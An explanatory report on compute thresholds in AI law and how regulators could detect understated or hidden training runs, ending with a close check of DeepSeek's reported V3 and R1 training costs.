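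Casper and colleagues want to exempt safety work and the other two do not, which reverses the usual pattern. Casper and colleagues worry that developers will do less safety work if its compute counts toward a threshold, and they would require an auditable justification for each exemption. Erben and colleagues reply that safety training is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Their objection seems stronger, because fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests probably takes too little compute to affect most totals, while an exemption would give developers another category in which to hide compute.

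Merged models are also difficult to count. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission would count the total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute when the models become parts of a mixture of experts, because combining models may not add new abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

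### How American laws count

American laws use a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced reporting duties at 10²⁶ operations in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by using integer arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modifications.

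California's definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or failed experiments, and it sets no margin of error. On a literal reading, the training compute of the model in the worked example is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under California's rules and 10.4 × 10²⁴ under the EU's. Both figures are far below California's threshold, but a developer whose model used ten times as much compute could truthfully report 8.4 × 10²⁵ to California, which is still below the threshold, and 1.04 × 10²⁶ to the EU. An outsider who saw both figures might wrongly conclude that the developer had lied to one of the regulators.

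The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, and have since amended, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute costs. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This would have brought cheap distilled models under the law without adding the original model's compute to each one's total.

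SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. Casper and colleagues want either one to be enough, because developers can trade compute for money. For example, a developer can buy text written by people, which takes no compute, or generate it by machine, which costs less but takes a lot of compute. If a law requires both thresholds, a developer can avoid it by staying below either one.

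### Is compute worth counting?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds will soon be out of date. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later.

Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama but used only about 5 times as much training compute, because it trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. The 6 · P · D formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama. A roughly fivefold reduction in training compute is still a large improvement for a single year. If models in general improved this much, a developer could stay under a compute threshold with a model that would have needed well over that amount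 a year before.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. They see a threshold as a first filter that identifies models for closer examination. Capability tests should then help determine which safeguards each model needs. Those tests are better guides to risk, but developers can run them only once a model exists, whereas they can estimate compute before training starts. Heim and Koessler also expect efficiency to improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust the thresholds.

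This defence works well for harmless models that the filter catches, because an examination can correct the mistake. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be examined. The EU can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but only if someone notices it. Erben and colleagues, who also support thresholds, concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Some models now perform better because they use more compute on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

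### Has the EU changed its threshold?

Critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. The case for lowering it is that more efficient training lets developers build equally capable models with less compute. The case for raising it is that a growing number of models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and regulators can examine only a limited number. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, reviewing it twice a year and concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

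The European Commission can change the number through secondary legislation (a delegated act), but it appears not to have done so. A regulation amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. The 2025 guidelines also appear to be current. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a misprint, since the Commission gives 18 July 2025.

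A model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP is now far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 46 times as much. When notifying the Commission, the developer of such a model can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise. The developer has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the extra duties continue to apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. A developer near the threshold therefore has a legal alternative to understating its compute, but it has to let the regulator examine the model first.

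## How could a regulator detect a false compute figure?

A developer can hide compute from a regulator by understating the size of a training run or by not declaring the run at all. The regulator can check a declared figure by asking for records about a model it already knows of. Finding an undeclared run is usually harder, because the regulator has to look for computing capacity that nobody has accounted for.

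Regulators still rely mostly on developers' own figures. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, which describes a prototype for measuring training compute from outside, states that current laws have no way of verifying them. This is slightly too strong for the EU. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, can request information from a developer and demand its documents, although the developer also writes those documents.

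### Comparing a developer's figures with one another

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators begin with triangulation, which means checking a reported figure against estimates from other methods or records. EU law already requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document how much compute, training time and energy the model took, and to hand this over on request. Regulators can then compare an estimate based on the chips with one based on the model's architecture.

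Erben and colleagues would treat it as evidence of non-compliance if the two figures differed by more than a factor of 10, or if the developer's figures contradicted its other disclosures. They chose such a large factor because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. For smaller gaps, the regulator could ask the developer to justify the numbers it put into each formula. These suggestions do not bind the Commission.

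A developer could report a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 0.9 × 10²⁵ and pass this test. The true figure is 1.67 times the reported one, which is within the range of honest disagreement and far below a factor of 10. But the false figure would place the model 10 percent below the EU threshold when it is actually 50 percent above it. The understatement also exceeds the Commission's 30 percent margin, but the comparison would not prove that.

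Triangulation is better at catching mistakes and careless lies than careful ones, because a careful liar could make the two estimates agree. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer reports 15 trillion tokens and reduces the reported chip-hours by the same proportion, both methods give 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An honest developer whose estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 would look more suspicious. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that triangulation cannot detect fraudulent reporting if all the figures come from the developer.

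The regulator learns more by asking about the inputs. Suppose the developer trained this model on 10,000 H100s for 50 days, or 12 million chip-hours, at 35 percent utilisation. It could report the chip-hours correctly but claim 21 percent utilisation, which again gives 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both percentages are within the 15 to 35 percent that Denain and Wu consider normal for pre-training. A regulator could ask what utilisation the same engineers achieved on their other runs, and why it was so much lower on this one.

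Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the Commission when they commit chips to the main training run, usually between a few days and two weeks before it starts. By then they have a finished design, a schedule and a utilisation estimate from smaller experiments. If the regulator has these on file, a developer can't easily invent a lower utilisation afterwards. However, a developer that claims it will stay below the threshold has no duty to notify, so the regulator would have to request its plans.

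### Energy bills and cloud records

Some records come from companies with less reason to lie, such as electricity suppliers. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum power, by 1.82 for the surrounding hardware, and by another factor for cooling and losses. If an H100 draws 700 watts and cooling and losses add 10 percent, the 10,000 chips need about 14 megawatts, or 17 gigawatt-hours over 50 days. A developer that reported only 7.2 million chip-hours would have to explain what used the other 7 gigawatt-hours.

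Energy use is weaker evidence of how much the chips calculated while they were on. The electricity bill also covers everything else in the building, so the regulator needs figures for the specific run. EU law requires developers to document a model's energy consumption but allows them to estimate it.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which keep records for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these mostly non-confidential records can show what type of work a customer did and how much compute it took. The type is often clear from the hardware. A customer that spends several months renting tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network is probably training a large model.

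The amount of compute is harder to establish. Multiplying the rented chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper bound, which in this example is 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true and false figures are both well below it. The cloud provider's bill would expose a developer that concealed 4.8 million chip-hours, but not one that declared them all and either lied about utilisation or falsely attributed 40 percent of the hours to failed experiments, which the EU doesn't count. Data on network traffic and on how busy the chips were would narrow the range of possible figures.

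A cloud check is also less independent when the developer and the provider belong to the same company. Google, for example, develops models and runs a cloud business, so a regulator that asked Google Cloud about a Google model would be getting its answer from the company that reported the figure.

Jurisdiction is another obstacle. Erben and colleagues report that around 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof. Honest developers just below the threshold might do so gladly, and if most did, regulators could reasonably pay more attention to those that refused.

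American law may limit what cloud providers can do for a regulator. *Compute Monitoring*, a law-journal article, warns that a court could treat a provider as an agent of the government if the provider has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. The Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches would then apply. Usage figures that a provider already collects may have less protection than the encrypted content of a customer's work, which is a reason to base checks on billing data.

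### Working backwards from performance

Epoch AI's method infers training compute from benchmark scores, so it needs no records from the developer. Its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise to detect underreporting when the true figure is only 1.67 times the reported one. Erben and colleagues suggest using the method for spot checks on models whose developers report compute clearly below the threshold.

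If a developer reports 10²⁴ FLOP but its model performs like others that took 3 × 10²⁵, the mismatch can justify an investigation. It doesn't prove that the reported figure is false, because better data or a more capable teacher model may explain the performance. Comparing performance also misses lies about models that perform poorly for the compute they used.

Even imperfect checks make false reporting harder, because the developer in the example would need logs, test results and explanations consistent with its claim of 21 percent utilisation.

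### Finding an undeclared run

A developer that hides a whole run still needs chips, electricity and space. At 35 percent utilisation, about 3,300 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in 100 days. Under the same assumptions as before, they would draw less than 5 megawatts. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level of the American thresholds, would take ten times as many chips and about 47 megawatts, so a search for hidden clusters is much more likely to find it.

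If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can identify it. Banks already have to "know their customers" to prevent money laundering, and regulators could require cloud providers to establish who owns a company that rents large amounts of compute, and what it wants the compute for. The revoked Executive Order 14110 told American cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and to report them to the government. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for identity checks and record-keeping, which would also have covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services, according to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*

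The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a stricter system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. This would stop undeclared runs on rented hardware in participating countries before they started. The Board warns that developers could rent data centres in other jurisdictions. A developer with its own data centre would also avoid the check.

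Regulators can find privately owned clusters by mapping the large ones from public announcements, compulsory reports and their own monitoring. Companies sometimes volunteer the information, as Meta did when it announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. This would have covered the largest facilities, but a cluster 30 times smaller than that threshold could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. To catch clusters that small, the EU would need a much lower limit and would have to process many more reports.

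Records of chip sales could fill some of the gaps. TSMC alone manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so regulators could start counting at only a few places. If sellers disclosed their large transactions, regulators could compare them with the known clusters and ask where any missing chips went. Resale and smuggling would make the records less reliable over time. Most chip sellers are also outside the EU.

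Governments can look for data centres using satellite images, other remote sensors and electricity data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates these methods, which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, from inspections that need its consent and methods that depend on rules for the hardware. Satellite images may show a large new building with a substation and cooling equipment, but not how many operations the computers inside perform. A 5-megawatt cluster in an existing building would be hard to single out. Erben and colleagues consider unilateral monitoring intrusive and would use it only as a last resort, for high-risk developers suspected of persistent fraud.

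Each of these measures stops working below some size. *Is a Pause Enforceable?*, a post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, calls that size a breakdown point and lists one for each way of detecting hidden capacity. A regulator that lowers its compute threshold to keep up with more efficient training may therefore end up with a rule it can't enforce.

The EU has one advantage because the AI Act's duties apply to models that developers place on the market. A training run that matters under the Act should eventually lead to a product that regulators can test. They could compare the models on the market with the notifications they have received and investigate any strong model that developers have not reported. This comparison would not reveal a model that a company trained for secret internal use.

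### Detecting runs divided into smaller jobs

A developer might divide a training run into jobs that are each too small to report. This is known as compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank transfers to avoid money-laundering rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for cloud providers to detect it. They make five assumptions:

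- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support the training of the most advanced models.
- The providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar data without reading the customer's code.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, so forcing it to take three years or more is good enough.

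In this method, the provider first classifies each job. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise it checks the total number of operations, the operations per second and the speed of the connections between servers. A job that exceeds all three limits is classified as training, one that exceeds one or two as potentially training, and the rest as non-training. For a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, so that the provider notices jobs that are parts of a larger run.

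The provider then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of the two. If the total compute or the average speed exceeds its limit, the provider flags the customer for inspection. For example, three consecutive jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations each add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and would trigger a flag.

Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would catch every kind of structuring they consider except one. They point out that a customer can add fake activity to disguise a job but cannot remove the operations that training needs. They argue from assumptions and have not tested the method on real or simulated workloads, so they report no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

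False alarms could be a serious problem at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes at least three years if the speed limit is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. For 10²⁵ operations, the limit falls to the peak speed of about 107 H100s. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, a customer could rent that many for $1.4 million to $2.8 million a year. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections on the grounds that very few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but many more can afford 107 chips.

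The exception is a run whose parts can train almost independently. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every step, which requires very fast connections. Researchers have reduced this traffic about 500-fold for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, using four groups of eight chips. Seferis and Fist expect that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large, regular and detectable flow of data for the biggest models. It is unclear how long this will remain true. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that newer algorithms could allow developers to train the most advanced models on scattered hardware instead of in a large data centre.

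The weakest assumption is probably that providers share information with each other. Seferis and Fist say that such sharing exists only in part, and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Without sharing, a provider would see only the jobs on its own machines.

Experiments on job classification are encouraging but limited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model in data from an MIT computing cluster. Their accuracy falls when training is spread across several providers. Even at 95 percent accuracy, most alarms can be false. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are undeclared training runs and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both these runs and other jobs, it correctly flags nine or ten runs and wrongly flags about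 50 other jobs.

### Verification without trusting the developer

Rival governments would want stronger evidence than a company's documents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how such governments could check large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. A verifier must confirm that the declared work took place as described, that known data centres did no other large-scale computing and that no large data centres remain hidden. It may also need to confirm that a model passes certain tests.

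Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could provide substantial evidence on its own if fully developed, so a developer would have to evade several at once.

| Layer | How it would work | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Some components exist, but not a secure complete system |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
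| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power or other emissions, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Small prototypes and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready to use, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use, but staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | Already exists, but outsiders struggle to check the findings |

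The personnel-based layers need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Most of the relevant work from 2026 concerns the analogue-sensor layer and the associated replay of training.

### Replaying part of a training run

A verifier could check a declared run by repeating some of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters in a file called a checkpoint, and records which data it used before the next one. It commits to these records so that it can't change them later. The verifier then picks a few stretches, trains from the saved parameters on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Proof-of-learning is an early version of this idea.

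Repeating the whole training run would cost about as much as the original. A fresh run would not produce a matching model either, even if the developer had been honest, because training starts from random parameters, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains. Rerunning a short stretch of training from a fixed starting point should give nearly the same result each time.

A repeated calculation won't match the original exactly, because computers round their results, and the order in which a chip adds up numbers affects the rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026), which aims to reproduce these effects, notes that the same calculation can give different results on different chips, or on one chip that schedules its work differently. The discrepancies grow over a long run. A verifier must therefore allow some difference to avoid accusing honest developers, but allowing too much might let dishonest ones through. *OVIG*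 (2026) compares the gradients (the calculated changes to the parameters) and uses experiments to set a boundary for harmless differences.

If a developer has falsified 10 percent of the stretches of a training run, 30 random checks will find at least one false stretch with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only 1 percent are false, the probability is 26 percent. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays with fast "fingerprints" of the model's behaviour. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method added very little work for the developer. These models are small; a dense model with 2 billion parameters would need over 800 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

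In the earlier example, the developer trained on 25 trillion tokens and reported 15 trillion. Its records would have to show how random parameters became the finished model with 40 percent of the training missing. If it removed one block from the middle, it would leave a jump between two checkpoints that the reported training could not have produced. Checking 30 random stretches out of 1,000 would have only a 3 percent chance of including that jump, so the verifier should also look for unusually large jumps.

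Replay confirms the work that a developer declares, but it doesn't reveal separate work that the developer leaves out. A developer could provide flawless records of its main run and omit the compute it used to generate private synthetic data, even though that compute counts towards the EU total. To detect the omission, the verifier needs an independent estimate of all the work the chips did.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace replay. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the model or the data. *OVIG* describes such proofs as too costly and difficult for routine training of large models.

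### Measuring power from outside

Every operation uses energy, so a trusted meter outside the chips might show how many operations they performed. *FLOP Around and Find Out* tested this on two older Nvidia V100 chips with 88 simulated training jobs. The system was fitted to some of the jobs, then used the chips' readings to estimate the number of operations in the rest. The best version had a median error of 10.4 percent, and a simpler one that used only power readings had an error of 12.9 percent.

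In tests, the strongest strategy for deceiving the system raised its median error to about 25 percent. In the worst case the estimate was 41 percent too low, about as far off as the false figure in the example, which is 40 percent below the true one. The version that was most accurate on honest jobs was also the easiest to deceive. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a real developer might be able to manipulate, and the same person designed both the system and the ways of deceiving it.

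Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work a developer could hide even from a perfect meter. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. If the verifier doesn't know these, it has to allow for an honest run that uses a lot of energy, and a dishonest developer can use the difference:

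Hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + S] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation, and S is the uncertainty about energy used for things other than computing, such as cooling. Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and uses between 1 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while hidden operations use at least 0.8. If S is zero, the developer could hide (1.4 − 1) × 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percent of capacity. The time that the declared work leaves free also limits the hidden work.

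In measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. Real hardware may not reach this worst case, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent. When they let the verifier repeat the declared work under the same conditions and added other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent.

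The developer in the example conceals 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 percent of what its 10,000 chips could have performed in 50 days. If H100s behaved like A100s, that would be well below the most a developer could hide from a power meter alone in the worst case, but above the 5.9 percent it could hide if the meter were combined with replay and the other restrictions. The combination could therefore expose a lie that the cheaper checks miss.

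A verifier may only need to know whether a data centre is training a model when it claims to be answering users' questions. During training, the chips calculate together, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that detects training by tracking this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

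In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. Only one of eight ways to hide a run defeated the method, concealing training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training experiments, an operator hiding a run needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

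Six months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no published study of false alarms in power-based detection, so these figures fill a gap. But Kimpson and colleagues generated the power data with a model, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Disguising jobs can also make other detection methods much less accurate. One classifier that used the chips' own readings was 98.2 percent accurate on ordinary jobs but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised ones.

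### Tamper-resistant records in the chips

Chips could also log their own activity for regulators to inspect. Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential design for this in 2023, in which governments would track the chips from the factory onwards. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology was still unavailable and would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers.

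Some of the components exist. Recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which protects data and code while the chip uses them and can help prove which program ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every attack by a state, and *OVIG* notes that trusted hardware can have weaknesses in the chip or the computer around it. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to trust a chip's own readings does not yet exist.

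Experts disagree widely about how long it would take to build hardware that rival states could trust. The most optimistic estimate the Board cites is two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic experts think such hardware is impossible to build. Older chips would remain in use for some time after the new hardware reached that stage. The Board suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails.

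## Do published training costs match what developers spend?

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training its V3 model is probably the most disputed cost an AI developer has published. DeepSeek also published the numbers behind it, so outsiders can check much of the arithmetic.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hours of chip time used to train the model on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules.

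| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 hourly rate is an assumed rental price. Denain and Wu assume a range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, at which the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

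DeepSeek adds that the total covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. During post-training, V3 also learned from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, which work through problems at length before answering. The table does not list the cost of training that R1 model, though Casper and colleagues would count it.

DeepSeek stated the main exclusions beside the figure, so this is a weak example of selective accounting. However, the report's abstract encourages a broader interpretation by giving 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning any exclusions.

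### From one training run to a whole company

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The accompanying paper gave no training cost, and commentators used V3's figure instead, often rounded to $6 million. Epoch AI noted at the time that people often confused V3's pre-training with the later work that turned it into R1. Some commentators treated $6 million as the price of building a leading AI company and concluded that the industry had bought far too many chips. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

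The cost of R1 itself came out in September 2025, when *Nature* published a fuller version of the paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, took 101,000 of those hours, creating training data took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000. Reuters reported in a headline that DeepSeek's hit model had cost just $294,000 to train.

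That sum covers only DeepSeek's work on top of V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training. V3-Base had already taken 2.783 million GPU hours. Together they took 2.93 million hours, or $5.86 million, so $294,000 is about 5 percent of the cost of training R1 from scratch. The $294,000 figure also appears to leave out preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

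Epoch AI had estimated in January that the R1 stage cost about $1 million, more than three times the reported figure. The gap probably arose because Epoch AI overestimated how many answers the model generated at each training step. It assumed 65,536, based on its reading of DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this was its largest source of uncertainty. When Guo and colleagues applied the R1-Zero method to a smaller model, they used 512.

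### The $1.6 billion estimate

In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They call the $6 million headline figure wrong, and compare it to presenting one part of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

They are right about the headline, but their estimate does not contradict DeepSeek's figure. The estimate covers about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including H100s, H800s and slower H20s, which DeepSeek shares with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The two companies use the chips for financial trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. DeepSeek's figure is for training V3, which used 2,048 chips for about 57 days.

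The two figures are fairly consistent. If the chips last four years and the $944 million covers the same period, the total of $2.54 billion comes to about $1.45 per chip-hour with constant use, or about $2.07 if the chips are idle 30 percent of the time. DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 is therefore reasonable even on the estimate that people most often cite against it.

| Figure | What it covers | Main omissions |
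|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Turning V3-Base into R1 | V3-Base, preparatory experiments |
| $5.576 million | The official training of V3 | Earlier research, failed experiments, salaries |
| $1.6 billion plus $944 million | Buying and running all the servers | Salaries; it is not the cost of any one model |

None of these figures measures the total compute DeepSeek used to develop V3, including the experiments. If V3's final run used 9.6 to 22.6 percent of the research compute, like the runs Denain and Wu studied, the total would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only a guess at the scale, since DeepSeek may have worked quite differently.

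V3 still seems to have been cheap. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that DeepSeek used for comparison, at tens of millions of dollars. On training cost alone, V3 was several times cheaper. That gap is impressive, but much smaller than the one between $6 million and the billions that American companies raise.

### Checking the chip-hours

Some sceptics doubted even the narrow figure and suspected DeepSeek of hiding chips or hours. The two methods of counting compute described earlier provide a test. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

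6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At a 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the reported pre-training hours could have supplied at most:

(2.664 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chips therefore needed a utilisation of about 35 percent, at the upper end of Denain and Wu's normal range.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper, counts 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion in the short formula. The higher count raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the required utilisation to 39 percent. DeepSeek reports a measured utilisation of 38.9 percent. It also reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or about 2.67 million chip-hours, which is within 0.2 percent of the original figure.

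Outsiders can verify some of the inputs better than others:

- **Parameters.** DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can count them. Epoch AI calculated from the model's configuration file that 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters belong to the experts that V3 switches on and off.
- **Peak speed.** Zhao and colleagues report 432 trillion FLOP per second as 43.73 percent of the peak, which implies a peak of 988 trillion. This matches the faster of the two versions of the H800.
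- **Tokens and hours.** Only DeepSeek has the records. Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size.

DeepSeek performed many of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which raises the chips' peak speed without changing the number of operations. The faster version of the H800 has an 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion FLOP per second, so the utilisation falls to 17 percent. Epoch AI got 23 percent because it assumed the slower version, which has a peak of about 1,500 trillion. DeepSeek mixed 16-bit and 8-bit calculations, so the appropriate peak for V3 is between the figures for the two formats.

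Either way, the reported hours were enough to train V3. Epoch AI argues that they are, if anything, high for a model of this design. It attributes this to the data that a mixture of experts must constantly send between chips. Each token requires several such transfers. Epoch AI roughly calculates that just one of them, added up over all tokens, would have taken more than 11 days if DeepSeek had relied on the slower of its two networks and had not run calculations at the same time.

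Epoch AI also answers the objection that V3 performs too well for its reported compute. V3 beats Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute to train, but Llama lacked several of V3's design improvements. DeepSeek had developed and published most of these during 2024. Epoch AI concludes that there is no evidence of underreporting.

The cross-check makes some lies implausible. If DeepSeek had used ten times as many chip-hours on the same training, its chips would have run at 3.5 percent of their 16-bit peak, which would be very wasteful for engineers this skilled. But the check cannot rule out a lie that changes the tokens and the hours together. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million chip-hours and halved both numbers in its report, the utilisation would still be 35 percent. V3's performance would not expose the lie either, because estimates of compute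 from benchmark scores are too imprecise to detect a twofold understatement. Calculations about the final run also cannot show how many other runs came before it.

### Did DeepSeek learn from its rivals' models?

A model can also be cheap to train because its developer used the outputs of another company's model. If DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, OpenAI paid for part of the work, and another developer might not be able to train a similar model for $6 million, even if DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are correct.

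Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, a use that OpenAI's terms of service forbid. Guo and colleagues, responding for DeepSeek, state that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. They say that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but that DeepSeek did not intentionally include such answers in the last phase of pre-training. For R1, they describe reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek's own models.

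This account is plausible because AI-written text is common on the web, and it would explain why a DeepSeek model might resemble OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot test the account without the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. The three companies did not immediately respond to journalists.

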